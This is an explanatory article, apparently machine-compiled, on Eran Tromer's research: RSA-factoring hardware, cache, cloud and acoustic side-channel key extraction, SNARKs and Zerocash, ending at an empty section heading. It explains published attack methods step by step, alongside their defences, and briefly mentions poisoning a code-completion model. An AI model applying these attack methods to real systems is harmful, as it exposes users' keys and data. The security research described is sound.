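# Eran Tromer: his work on code-breaking, side channels, zero-knowledge proofs and machine-learning security

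## Who is Eran Tromer, and what did his doctorate show?

Eran Tromer is a computer scientist who works on cryptography and information security. He is a professor at Boston University, in both the computer science department and the Questrom School of Business, and directs graduate studies in computer science. He says he is particularly interested in cryptography in the real world, "where computation is faulty and leaky". Much of his research exploits the fact that a working cipher runs on a chip that draws power, makes noise and shares memory with other programs. With various co-authors, he has designed machines for breaking codes, recovered secret keys through side channels (information that leaks from how a computation runs, such as its timing or sound) and shown how an attacker can corrupt a code-completion model. He has also built defences, above all short proofs that a computer ran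 a program correctly. He is a founding scientist of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that relies on such proofs and can hide who paid whom.

Tromer received his doctorate in 2007 from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, where his adviser was Adi Shamir, the S in RSA. According to Tel Aviv University, he then did research at MIT and Microsoft Research before joining its computer science faculty. He was at MIT by June 2009, when *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) listed both MIT and Weizmann addresses for him. Ramot, Tel Aviv University's technology-transfer company, lists him as a professor at the university and, at the same time, a research scientist at Columbia University. His 2020 paper on code completion gives both affiliations. He was at Boston University by April 2024, when its Hariri Institute for Computing announced him as a new faculty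 affiliate. That affiliation is separate from his professorship, so he may well have arrived earlier.

At Boston University he heads the Laboratory for Experimental Information Security (LEISec), which he previously ran at Tel Aviv. The lab studies side channels. He also cofounded SCIPR Lab, a research group that builds proof systems for checking computations, and ZKProof, an effort to standardise proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement. Boston University also lists him as a founder of Sealance, a company that develops privacy-preserving technology for financial regulation on blockchains.

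### Keys, AES and RSA

A key is a secret number that controls a cipher. The method of scrambling is public, and only someone with the right key can turn the scrambled text back into the message. Engineers measure keys in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries every key.

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a symmetric cipher, which means the sender and receiver use the same key and need a safe way to agree on it beforehand. It is the most widely used symmetric cipher and has resisted attacks well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, but the attack doesn't affect any system in use.

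RSA removes the need for a shared secret by giving each user two keys. Anyone may know the public key, which encrypts, while the owner alone holds the private key, which decrypts. Rivest and Kaliski (2003), in *RSA Problem*, set out the arithmetic. The public key is a pair of numbers (*n*, *e*), where *n*, the modulus, is the product of large primes, usually two of them, *p* and *q*. The sender turns a message *M* into

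*C* = *M*^*e* mod *n*,

meaning the remainder after dividing *M*^*e* by *n*. The owner recovers it as *M* = *C*^*d* mod *n*. The private number *d* satisfies *de* = 1 mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

For example, suppose *p* = 3 and *q* = 11. Then *n* = 33 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 20. Choosing *e* = 3 gives *d* = 7, since 3 × 7 = 21 leaves remainder 1 on division by 20. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and takes the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. The recipient decrypts it by computing 31⁷, which leaves remainder 4 on division by 33. An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31, and can work out the private 7 by factoring 33 into 3 and 11 and calculating 20. Factoring 33 is easy, but nobody has published a practical method for factoring a modulus of several hundred digits.

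No one has proved that factoring is hard. Shamir and Tromer (2003) observe in *On the Cost of Factoring RSA-1024* that confidence in RSA comes from the failure of many attempts to find an efficient factoring algorithm. The known algorithms are still far faster than trying every possible factor, so RSA needs much longer keys than AES for the same protection. According to Certicom, a company that promoted a rival to RSA, the US standards agency NIST matches a 128-bit AES key with a 3072-bit RSA key. In the early 2000s, RSA keys were commonly 1024 bits long, and the question was how much money it would take to break one.

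### The TWIRL design

Cryptographers usually estimate how hard an attack is by assuming it runs on something like an ordinary PC. In his dissertation, *Hardware-Based Cryptanalysis* (2007), Tromer examined attackers to whom this assumption does not apply. Half of the work covers secrets that leak through a processor's cache and through sound, and the other half covers attackers who build their own hardware to factor RSA keys. Custom code-breaking hardware had a precedent in 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent $210,000 on a machine that could find a key of DES, the predecessor of AES, in an expected 4.5 days.

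The number field sieve is the best published algorithm for factoring large numbers, and a simpler related method shows the principle. To factor 1649, the simpler method squares some numbers just above its square root and keeps the remainders after dividing by 1649. 41² leaves 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a perfect square, but both are products of tiny primes (32 = 2⁵ and 200 = 2³ × 5²), and multiplying them gives 6400, which is 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 itself leaves 114, the next step is to find a common divisor of 1649 and 114 − 80 = 34. That divisor is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

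The sieving step collects numbers that factor into small primes. The matrix step finds a set of them whose product is a square, which is a very large problem in linear algebra.

Sieving avoids testing each candidate by division. The multiples of a prime *p* recur every *p* places, so the algorithm jumps from one multiple to the next and adds log *p* to each one's total. A candidate *a* whose total *g*(*a*) = Σ log *p* passes a threshold has many small factors and goes on to further tests. For a 1024-bit key, Shamir and Tromer assumed about 270 million lines of candidates, each about 10¹⁵ candidates long. Every line needs two sieves, one with primes up to 3.5 billion and the other up to 26 billion.

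A PC doing this keeps the totals in memory and works through the primes one by one. Memory accounts for most of the cost, yet most of it sits idle at any moment. The mathematician Daniel J. Bernstein had made this point about the matrix step, arguing that designers should minimise construction cost multiplied by running time instead of counting processor instructions. Shamir's earlier TWINKLE design had swapped the roles of space and time in sieving by giving each prime its own cell on a wafer and stepping through the candidates over time. When a candidate was a multiple of a cell's prime, the cell flashed a light with brightness proportional to log *p*, and a sensor added up the light from all the cells.

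TWIRL (The Weizmann Institute Relation Locator) makes the same swap without optics. *Factoring Large Numbers with the TWIRL Device* (Shamir and Tromer, 2003) describes a device that uses standard silicon and handles thousands of candidates in each clock cycle, 4,096 in one sieve and 32,768 in the other. Thousands of copies of TWINKLE could do the same at thousands of times the price of one, but TWIRL gets most of that speed while storing the list of primes only once.

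Candidates flow down a pipeline 4,096 lanes wide while the logarithms travel across it, timed so that each logarithm reaches the right candidate. A prime in the millions or billions contributes so rarely that giving it its own circuit would be wasteful, so TWIRL keeps only a short record of it (the prime, a lane and a time) in cheap memory. A processor reads the records in a fixed cycle, sends off each contribution, works out when and where that prime is next due, and writes the record back to a location it will read just before then. More than 99.9% of the primes are handled this way. The rest contribute too often and get small dedicated circuits. TWIRL also runs the two sieves in series, so the more demanding one processes only the roughly one candidate in 5,000 that has passed the other.

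Shamir and Tromer's estimates for the sieving step alone were as follows.

| RSA key | Hardware | Sieving time | Manufacturing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | One wafer holding 79 devices | Under 10 minutes | About $5,000 |
| 768 bits | One wafer holding 6 clusters of devices | 95 days | About $5,000 |
| 1024 bits | 194 clusters of three wafers each | 1 year | About $10 million |

A 1024-bit cluster would need 33.4 seconds per line of candidates and 194 years for the whole job, so 194 clusters would be needed to finish in a year. Their silicon would cost $2.9 million. Packaging, power, cooling, supporting PCs and a generous margin for error bring the figure to $10 million, and designing the chip would add about $20 million. For comparison, the first public factoring of a 512-bit RSA key, in 1999, took hundreds of workstations many months. In the table, going from 512 to 1024 bits multiplies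 the product of price and running time by roughly a hundred million, which is why longer keys help so much.

The matrix step needed its own machine. In 2002, Tromer, Shamir, Arjen Lenstra and Jim Tomlinson had analyzed Bernstein's design for one. Their analysis and later work by others cut the estimated cost of the step from trillions of dollars to a few dozen million at most. By the time of his dissertation, Tromer estimated that hardware for both steps would cost a few million dollars and could factor one 1024-bit key a year.

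The contrast with "trillions" depends partly on which earlier estimate you use. Shamir and Tromer also mention an earlier lower bound of about $160 million for doing the job in one day, which left out the cost of memory. Still, the PC-based forecasts had supported a common belief that 1024-bit keys were safe for another 15 to 20 years, and TWIRL gave good reason to doubt it.

### A paper machine and longer keys

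TWIRL is a design on paper, and nobody has publicly reported building one. Shamir and Tromer had analysed the critical components but had not done a detailed chip layout, and they asked readers to treat their cost figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. At 1024 bits, one of the two device types fills an entire 30-centimetre wafer, so it would have to work around the manufacturing defects that every wafer contains. Their settings for the number field sieve were also partly guesswork. Tromer, Shamir, Kortsmit and colleagues (2003), in *Factoring estimates for a 1024-bit RSA modulus*, checked the draft paper's settings by estimating how many useful numbers they would yield for an actual 1024-bit challenge number, and the published version uses considerably different settings. Shamir and Tromer concluded that 1024-bit keys were beyond individual hackers, but that it was hard to name any specific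 obstacle that would stop a determined and well-funded organisation from breaking them within a few years.

RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company that sold RSA products, responded calmly. Its note *TWIRL and RSA Key Size* (2003) called the cost estimates "inconclusive" and argued that the design confirmed an old rule of thumb that a 1024-bit RSA key is about as strong as an 80-bit symmetric key, so anyone content with 80 bits had no new reason to worry. The same note nonetheless revised the laboratory's recommendations on key sizes. Scott Vanstone, writing for Certicom, which also had products to sell, drew a more alarming conclusion. He wrote that $10 million might be a good investment for certain parties, given how many online shops relied on 1024-bit keys. Hilarie Orman's draft guidance on key lengths for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards,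 includes a section headed "TWIRL Correction".

It is hard to say how much TWIRL contributed to the later move to longer keys, because the arrival of AES also encouraged it. A 128-bit cipher adds little security if a weaker RSA key protects it. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) notes that standard practice by then called for RSA keys of at least 2048 bits.

Public factoring has still not reached 1024 bits, which is slower progress than the 2003 paper might have suggested. The record then was 530 bits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, set the current record of 896 bits on 19 September 2026, using Anthropic's AI model Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the computation ran on idle graphics processors, and judges 2048-bit keys still out of reach for conventional computers. These public results do not rule out a secret machine.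 *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous tracker, credits this year's records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics, which fits Tromer's argument that the cost of factoring depends heavily on the hardware.

RSA is nevertheless on its way out, because a large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public and reported no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards. The Financial Times had already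 reported that the findings did not break 2048-bit RSA, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). But Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised treating anything that uses RSA as in urgent need of replacement, in a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

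## How did he read secret keys from caches, shared clouds and sound?

TWIRL uses an expensive machine to attack the mathematics of RSA. The other half of Tromer's dissertation, and much of his later work, attacks the computers that run ciphers. Even when a cipher is mathematically secure, the computer running it can leak the key through a side channel, sometimes in a few milliseconds.

### Reading AES keys from a cache

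A processor can read from its cache, a small fast memory, in about 0.3 nanoseconds, while reading from main memory takes 50 to 150. Programs running on the same processor share this cache. The operating system stops one program from reading another's data there, but it doesn't fully hide which parts of the cache the other program has used. Dag Arne Osvik, Shamir and Tromer published attacks based on this leak in 2006, and Tromer and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2009.

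In their main attack, the attacker runs a program without special privileges on the same processor as the victim. The attacker also needs a way to make the victim encrypt known data. On a Linux computer with an encrypted disk, for instance, anyone with permission to write to a single file can make the system encrypt data of their choice with the key that protects everyone's files.

Their most effective way of watching the cache is called Prime+Probe. The attacker fills the cache with their own data (the "prime" step) and then triggers an encryption. The cipher loads the data it needs, which pushes out some of the attacker's. The attacker then reads their data back and times each read (the "probe" step). A slow read means the attacker's data was no longer in the cache, so the cipher had probably used that part of it. The cache stores data in blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes long, and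 each block of memory can go in only a few places in the cache. A slow read therefore narrows down which blocks of memory the cipher used.

AES leaks in this way because fast software versions of it look up values in precomputed tables. In the first round of scrambling, the position of each lookup is

*x* = *p* ⊕ *k*,

where *p* is a byte of the message and *k* is a byte of the key. The symbol ⊕, or XOR, means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Each table has 256 entries of four bytes. A 64-byte line holds 16 entries, so the table fills 16 lines, and the top four bits of *x* determine which line the cipher uses.

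Suppose the message byte is 0011 1010 and the attacker sees the cipher use line 6, which is 0110 in binary. XOR is its own inverse, so the top four bits of the key byte are 0011 ⊕ 0110 = 0101. The bottom four bits stay hidden because they only affect the position within the line.

One observation isn't enough, because the cipher uses each table 36 times per encryption and so touches most lines anyway. The attacker therefore tests each guess about the key over many encryptions. If the guess is right, the cipher always uses the predicted line, but if it's wrong, that line goes unused about 10% of the time, which rules the guess out. With perfect measurements, a few dozen useful observations would reveal the top half of a key byte. Repeating this for all 16 bytes gives 64 of the key's 128 bits, but the other 64 are still too many to find by trial and error.

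The second round supplies the rest, because each lookup there depends on several key bytes at once. One of the positions is

*x*₂ = *s*(*p*₀ ⊕ *k*₀) ⊕ *s*(*p*₅ ⊕ *k*₅) ⊕ 2·*s*(*p*₁₀ ⊕ *k*₁₀) ⊕ 3·*s*(*p*₁₅ ⊕ *k*₁₅) ⊕ *s*(*k*₁₅) ⊕ *k*₂.

Here *s* is a fixed, public substitution, and the multiplications follow AES's rules for bytes. The attacker already knows the message and the top half of every key byte. The bottom half of *k*₂ doesn't affect which line the cipher uses, so the attacker only needs to find the bottom four bits of *k*₀, *k*₅, *k*₁₀ and *k*₁₅. That makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations, and a computer can check them all against the recorded measurements. Three similar equations cover the other twelve key bytes.

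Tromer and colleagues first tried this on OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. They recovered the full key from 300 encryptions on an Athlon 64 processor, which took 13 milliseconds. They needed 16,000 on a Pentium 4E. They then attacked dm-crypt, the disk-encryption system in Linux, and recovered its key after 800 writes to a file. The measurements took 65 milliseconds and the analysis took three seconds.

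These figures are for favourable conditions. The attacker knew how the victim's memory addresses mapped to the hardware. Without that knowledge, the OpenSSL attack on the Athlon needed 8,000 encryptions. The disk test also used a simple encryption mode, ECB, and the attack would be less efficient against the recommended mode. Prime+Probe still did far better than the alternatives of the time. Daniel J. Bernstein had independently found an attack that times the encryption itself, but Tromer and colleagues ran his code against dm-crypt for ten hours and got no signal.

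They also showed a version in which the attacker never learns what the victim is encrypting and only needs to know roughly what kind of data it is. It used a processor that runs two programs at once, so the attacker could watch the cache continuously. In English text, for example, most bytes are lowercase letters from *a* to *o*, which all begin with the bits 0110, so the cipher uses some cache lines more than others. A minute of watching gave about 46 bits of information about the key. This was well short of the whole key, but the researchers expected the second round to yield enough of the rest.

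Adding random delays to the encryption doesn't stop Prime+Probe, because the attacker times their own reads. Switching off the cache would work but would make encryption about 100 times slower. Replacing the tables with a single 256-byte table defeats the main attack, because that table fills only four cache lines and almost every encryption uses all of them, but an attacker who can watch individual lookups as they happen would still learn something.

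The most reliable software fix is to compute AES without tables. The most direct way of doing this makes AES more than ten times slower. Another way, called bitslicing, can match the speed of the table version, but only when the program can encrypt several blocks of data in parallel.

### Becoming a neighbour on Amazon's cloud

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, but several customers' machines may run on one physical server and share its cache. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) investigated whether an attacker could get onto the same physical server as a chosen victim, which they called co-residency, and what the attacker could learn from there. They studied Amazon's EC2 service and assumed that the attacker was an ordinary paying customer and that Amazon itself was trustworthy.

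They began by mapping EC2. Its US region had three zones with separate power and networking, and customers could choose from five types of virtual machine. The researchers launched 20 machines for each of the 15 combinations and recorded their internal network addresses. Each zone had its own range of addresses, within which machines of the same type were grouped. With data from 4,499 machines, they could usually infer a machine's zone and type from its address. An attacker could use EC2's directory to convert a victim's public address into an internal one, infer the zone and type from it, and order a matching machine.

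The attacker next had to check whether their virtual machine shared a server with the victim's. Each server had a management program that relayed network traffic for all its virtual machines, so the attacker could trace the route to the victim and see whether the last relay was the same as their own. To test this method, the researchers sent messages between pairs of their own machines through the server's hard disk. The sender read from the disk to signal a 1 and did nothing to signal a 0, while the receiver timed its own reads. A five-bit message arrived intact in 60 of 62 trials and with one wrong bit in the other two. The researchers concluded that the relay check gave effectively no false positives.

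Launching many machines and relying on chance had modest success. Over 18 days, 1,785 test machines ended up sharing hardware with 141 of 1,686 public web servers, or 8.4%. A better approach used EC2's tendency to put machines launched at around the same time on the same hardware. An attacker could wait for a victim's machine to restart, or flood a website with visits so that it automatically launched more machines. When the researchers started 20 machines within five minutes of a victim's launch, at least one shared the victim's hardware in 12 of 30 attempts, which is the 40% success rate the paper reports. At 10 cents per machine per hour, each attempt cost about $2.

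In those 30 attempts, the researchers targeted their own machines. They also got onto the same physical computers as demonstration servers run by two companies, RightScale and rPath, though a later attempt on rPath failed, probably because the computer was already full.

Once on the same server, they used an adapted version of Prime+Probe to measure how busy the cache was overall. On EC2, this was enough to detect when two virtual machines shared a server, without network-based checks. It also gave a rough estimate of a neighbouring website's traffic, as the readings rose clearly when the researchers increased requests for a large page from none to 50, 100 and 200 a minute.

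Ristenpart and colleagues also tested whether one virtual machine could detect typing in another on the same server. They used a local server much like Amazon's, kept it otherwise idle and fixed each virtual machine to a particular processor core. They could time keystrokes to within about 13 milliseconds, though they missed 5% of them and registered about one false keystroke every three seconds. Earlier research had shown that such timings can help an attacker work out a password. On EC2, where virtual machines moved between four cores, the researchers estimated that the attack would work only about a quarter of the time.

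They did not extract a cryptographic key on either system. The shared cache made this possible in principle, but movement between cores and noise from other customers made it much harder than on a single PC. The study's firmest finding is therefore that a stranger could get onto the same machine as a chosen target in a commercial cloud, cheaply and fairly reliably.

Ristenpart and colleagues suggested that providers could make mapping harder by randomising addresses or hiding the relays, but expected this only to slow a determined attacker. They argued that the only complete solution was to let customers pay for servers that nobody else could use. With good planning, this would waste no more than one server's capacity per customer.

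Cloud providers have since adopted virtual private clouds, which isolate customers' networks and make the 2009 mapping method ineffective. But by 2015, other researchers had found new ways to detect when virtual machines share a physical server on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The 2009 paper won a Test-of-Time Award from the conference where it first appeared.

### Listening to RSA

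The cache attacks require the attacker to run a program on the victim's computer or server, but the acoustic attack needs only a nearby microphone. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013), in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, recovered full 4096-bit RSA keys from laptops by recording the noise the machines made while decrypting.

The noise comes from the voltage regulator, the circuit that keeps the processor's voltage steady, rather than from the fan or the hard disk. A processor draws different amounts of power for different operations, and as the regulator adjusts, the changing currents make its capacitors and coils vibrate. Some people can hear this as a faint whine. To rule out electrical interference with the microphone, the researchers put a sheet of cork in front of it, and the signal almost vanished. In an old desktop computer, they traced the sound to the area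 of a single capacitor by chilling it with freezing spray, which altered the signal.

Shamir and Tromer had shown in 2004 that different RSA keys make different sounds, but they couldn't recover any bits of a key. A processor performs billions of steps per second, while an ordinary microphone picks up only about 20,000 vibrations per second and an ultrasound microphone a few hundred thousand, so neither can pick out a single step. The solution was to make the computer repeat a revealing step thousands of times, so that its effect lasted for hundreds of milliseconds.

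They attacked GnuPG, a popular open-source encryption program. To decrypt a message, GnuPG calculates with each of the two secret primes, *p* and *q*, in turn. The attacker finds *q* one bit at a time, starting with the highest bit, by sending GnuPG chosen ciphertexts (encrypted messages). The attacker builds each ciphertext from a test number that starts with the bits of *q* found so far, followed by a 0 for the next bit and 1s for the rest.

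For example, suppose *q* is a five-bit prime and the attacker knows only that it starts with 1. The test number is then 10111, or 23. If *q* is 29 (11101), its second bit is 1 and the test number is smaller than *q*, so dividing by *q* leaves a remainder of 23, which keeps the string of 1s. If *q* is 19 (10011), its second bit is 0 and the test number is larger than *q*, so the remainder is 4, which loses the string of 1s.

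GnuPG then uses this remainder in thousands of multiplications. Its multiplication method splits a long number into halves and subtracts one from the other. When both halves consist of 1s, the result is zero, and the program skips multiplying by it. Skipping this step changes the processor's power use and therefore the sound. In one example from Genkin and colleagues, the strongest tone was at 35.2 kHz when the secret bit was 0 and at 38.1 kHz when it was 1. The attack needs to recover only the top half of *q*, since a known mathematical method can supply the rest. Dividing the public modulus by *q* then gives *p*.

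The attacker also has to make the target computer decrypt the chosen ciphertexts, and the researchers did this by e-mail. Enigmail, an add-on for the Thunderbird mail program, automatically decrypted new messages to notify the user if the passphrase was blank or still in memory. An attacker could send one message after another, backdated or disguised as spam, and listen to each decryption.

Extracting a key from a Lenovo ThinkPad T61 in an ordinary office took about an hour. An Android phone 30 centimetres from the laptop was enough to attack some models. A professional microphone worked from about 1 metre, or 4 metres with a $40 parabolic reflector. In the 2014 conference version, Genkin and colleagues raised the maximum to 10 metres. Results varied a great deal between computers, and older laptops tended to leak more. The researchers worked mainly with old ThinkPads because they had plenty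 of them.

They reported the problem to GnuPG's developers before publishing, and corrected versions came out on the same day as the paper. The main remedy, blinding, stops the attacker from controlling the number that enters the calculation. The program picks a random number *r* and multiplies the ciphertext *C* by *r*^*e* before decrypting. Since

(*C* × *r*^*e*)^*d* = *M* × *r* mod *n*,

it can recover the message *M* by removing *r* at the end.

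Tromer and colleagues later found faster ways to pick up similar leaks. In 2014 they measured the voltage of a laptop's metal parts by touching the case or through the far end of a cable, and in some settings the measurement took only a few seconds. In 2015 they picked up the leaks with cheap radio receivers, and in 2016 they extracted keys from mobile phones. According to *Publications*, Tromer's list of his papers, he and nine co-authors reported in 2023 that they could recover keys from tiny fluctuations in the light of a device's power LED.

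### How well the defences hold

The usual defence against cache attacks is constant-time code, whose running time and pattern of memory use don't depend on a secret. It works only if the programmer knows what the processor leaks. Intel suggested one such measure for RSA, and OpenSSL adopted it. The program reads something from every line of a table at each lookup, so an attacker can't tell which line it needed. But Tromer and colleagues point out that the Athlon 64 also leaked some information about positions within a line, which this method doesn't hide.

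A fix for one side channel can also make another worse. In 2013 GnuPG's developers responded to a different cache attack by making the program multiply for every bit of the secret exponent, whether or not it needed the result. This hid the bits from the cache attack, but it also doubled the number of multiplications and made their rhythm more regular, which helped Genkin, Shamir and Tromer hear the difference they were listening for. Running other work on a second processor core to mask the noise also made their attack easier, because it shifted the useful signal to lower frequencies that are easier to record.

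The strongest protection against the AES attack is a processor with built-in AES circuits. These processors were just arriving in 2009 and are now standard in PCs and servers. The circuits need no tables in memory, so there are no lookups for Prime+Probe to detect. The protection depends on the circuits behaving the same way for every key, and it doesn't cover other software on the computer, including software that uses RSA.

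Blinding defeated the original acoustic attack, but a listener could still tell which of several keys a computer was using. That can matter even if the key stays secret. Genkin and colleagues give the example of an embassy decrypting a message with a key it uses only in particular diplomatic circumstances. GnuPG also had to be fixed again after the voltage and radio attacks.

The right kind of isolation depends on how the information leaks. A virtual machine keeps a customer's data separate but may still share a cache with other customers, whereas a dedicated server has no other customers on it. Sensitive installations sometimes put computers in metal enclosures that block radio signals, but these need ventilation, and the researchers recorded a usable sound signal through a professionally made shielded vent.

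Genkin and colleagues argue that cryptographic software should therefore provide much of the protection against leaks. Hardware would have to protect every computation, even though most are not sensitive, and some leaks come from the features that make processors fast. A program can focus on the few calculations that involve a key and ensure that any leaked information is useless to an attacker.

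## How do his zero-knowledge proofs work, and what went wrong in Zcash?

The 2009 cloud study assumed that Amazon itself was trustworthy, but Tromer's work on proofs drops that assumption. Suppose a customer rents a computer for a long calculation. The answer may be wrong because the provider cut corners or a faulty chip changed the result, and repeating the calculation to check it would defeat the purpose of renting the computer. Tromer and his co-authors want the provider to send a short proof with the answer, which anyone can check much faster than they could redo the calculation.

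Such a proof needs soundness, which means that no one can feasibly produce an accepted proof of a false statement. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so the calculation can use private data. A SNARK is a short proof that is quick to check and that the prover sends to the verifier in a single message. The name stands for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge" and comes from a 2012 paper by Nir Bitansky, Ran Canetti, Alessandro Chiesa and Tromer. Cryptographers say "argument" because soundness holds only against cheating provers with limited computing power. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must know the secret data that makes the statement true.

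### From a calculation to a short proof

The SNARKs in Zcash's first version start by turning a calculation into a list of multiplications, which cryptographers call a circuit. Suppose someone wants to prove that they know a number *x* whose fourth power is 81, without revealing that *x* is 3. The circuit has two multiplications, *x* × *x* = *u* and *u* × *u* = 81. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and secrets that are much harder to guess.

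The prover packs the values into three polynomials. *A* and *B* give the two numbers being multiplied and *C* gives the result, with the first multiplication at *t* = 1 and the second at *t* = 2. Here,

*A*(*t*) = *B*(*t*) = 6*t* − 3 and *C*(*t*) = 72*t* − 63.

At *t* = 1 these give 3 × 3 = 9, and at *t* = 2 they give 9 × 9 = 81. So *A* × *B* − *C* is zero at both points, which means that (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2) divides it exactly:

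*A*(*t*) × *B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) = 36(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2).

A cheat who tries *x* = 2 gets *u* = 4 and then needs 4 × 4 to equal 81. Their version of *A* × *B* − *C* isn't zero at *t* = 2, so no replacement for the 36 can make the two sides match for every *t*.

The verifier can therefore check all the multiplications together by testing the equation at one random point, *s*. Two different polynomials with highest power *d* agree at no more than *d* points. Even for a calculation with millions of steps, that is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁷⁶ possible values of *s*, so a false claim almost certainly fails. The verifier tests only one point however long the calculation was, so the proof is short and quick to check.

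To hide the secret, the prover adds random multiples of (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2) to the three polynomials. This randomizes their values at *s* but preserves the divisibility. Further checks force the prover to build all three polynomials from the same set of numbers.

The test fails if the prover knows *s*, because they can then choose numbers that fit at that point alone. These systems therefore need a trusted setup, in which someone picks *s*, publishes disguised versions of *s*, *s*², *s*³ and so on, and destroys the original. The disguised numbers let a prover evaluate polynomials at *s* without learning *s*. But anyone who secretly kept *s* could forge proofs forever.

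In 2015 Tromer, Eli Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Matthew Green and Madars Virza published a way for several participants to share this job. Each contributes a secret number, and *s* depends on all of them, so *s* stays unknown as long as at least one participant destroys their number. Bowe, Gabizon and Green built on that work for Zcash in *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK*.

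### Proofs about other proofs, and about ordinary programs

Proof-carrying data, which Chiesa and Tromer introduced in 2010, lets a recipient check data that several people have changed in turn. For example, a camera might sign a photograph, which one editor then crops and another brightens before it reaches a newspaper. The camera's signature no longer matches the edited picture, so each editor attaches a proof that their own change was allowed and that the picture they received came with a valid proof. The newspaper checks only the last proof, which covers every step back to the camera, and never sees what the first editor cropped out. Assa Naveh and Tromer applied the idea to photographs in a 2016 system called PhotoProof.

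The 2010 design required each participant to have a trusted signing device, such as a smart card. In 2013 Bitansky, Canetti, Chiesa and Tromer showed how to use SNARKs instead. A SNARK can prove that a program ran correctly, including a program that checks another SNARK. Such nested proofs were very slow to make, because the arithmetic used to check a proof didn't suit the arithmetic used to make one. In 2014 Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza avoided the mismatch by using a pair of elliptic curves (the mathematical structures used to disguise the numbers), each suited to checking proofs made with the other.

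Using these proofs on ordinary programs also required turning the programs into circuits. "SNARKs for C", a 2013 paper by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Daniel Genkin, Tromer and Virza, did this for programs in C, a common programming language. Their system translated a program into instructions for a simple imaginary processor, then proved that the processor had followed them.

Memory was difficult to check because a program might write a number at step 12 and read it back at step 9,000, and a circuit that compared every pair of steps would be huge. The researchers had the prover list the steps twice, once in order of time and once sorted by memory address. The circuit uses the first list to check each instruction. It uses the second to check that a read returned the right value, by looking at the entry just before it. Another part of the circuit confirms that both lists contain the same steps.

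In 2014 Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza extended this to a von Neumann architecture, the design used in most computers, which stores a program in the same memory as its data. One setup then worked for any program up to a chosen size and running time. They tested programs of up to 10,000 instructions running for up to 32,000 steps. The proofs were 288 bytes at the same security level as 128-bit AES, and checking one typically took 5 milliseconds. An ordinary processor runs 32,000 steps in far less than a millisecond, so the proof saved the verifier no time for programs this small. But the checking time stayed the same for longer programs, and the proof could keep the program's data secret. SCIPR Lab released the proof system in libsnark, an open-source library.

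### Following a Zerocash coin

Bitcoin's users go by pseudonyms, but its ledger shows every payment, so analysts can often work out who paid whom. An earlier proposal, Zerocoin, hid a payment's origin but not its destination or amount. *Zerocash* (2014), by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Christina Garman, Green, Ian Miers, Tromer and Virza, describes a currency that hides all three.

Suppose Alice wants to turn five ordinary coins into one private coin worth 5. She publishes a commitment, which is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the coin's value, her address and some random numbers. The commitment fixes these details without revealing them, because nobody can feasibly work out the details from the hash or find different ones that produce the same hash. The amount is still public, since everyone sees her give up five ordinary coins.

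The network arranges all the commitments in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. To show that a commitment is in the tree, Alice needs only the neighbouring hash at each level, which is three hashes for eight coins and about 20 for a million. She uses these hashes inside a zero-knowledge proof, so others learn that her coin is in the tree but not which one it is.

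Each coin also has a serial number, calculated from its owner's secret key and a random number in the coin. Alice has to publish it when she spends the coin, and the network rejects any serial number that has already been published, so she can't spend the coin twice. Without her key, nobody can match the serial number to the commitment. Virza's slides for the 2015 Scaling Bitcoin conference trace the basic idea to an earlier scheme by Sander and Ta-Shma. Zerocash added direct payments and the ability to split coins.

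Now Alice pays Bob 3 and keeps 2 as change. She publishes the old coin's serial number, commitments for the two new coins, and a SNARK proving that:

- the old coin's commitment is in the tree, and she knows the secret key that controls it
- the serial number belongs to that coin
- the new coins are worth as much as the old one, and neither has a negative value.

Without the last condition, Alice could split a coin worth 5 into one worth 8 and another worth −3, and throw the second away. She also encrypts the details of Bob's coin and puts them on the ledger for him to find. The new coin's serial number depends on Bob's secret key, so Alice can't spend it or tell when he does.

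A Zerocash payment was less than a kilobyte in size and took less than 6 milliseconds to check, according to the paper's abstract. These figures may be slightly off, because Parno (2015), in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, found a flaw in the underlying proof system and noted that fixing it would affect the performance reported in several papers, including the Zerocash paper.

Zcash launched in 2016 as a working currency based on Zerocash, with Tromer as a founding scientist. The Zerocash paper won a Test of Time Award in 2024 from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where it first appeared.

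### The 2018 flaw in the setup

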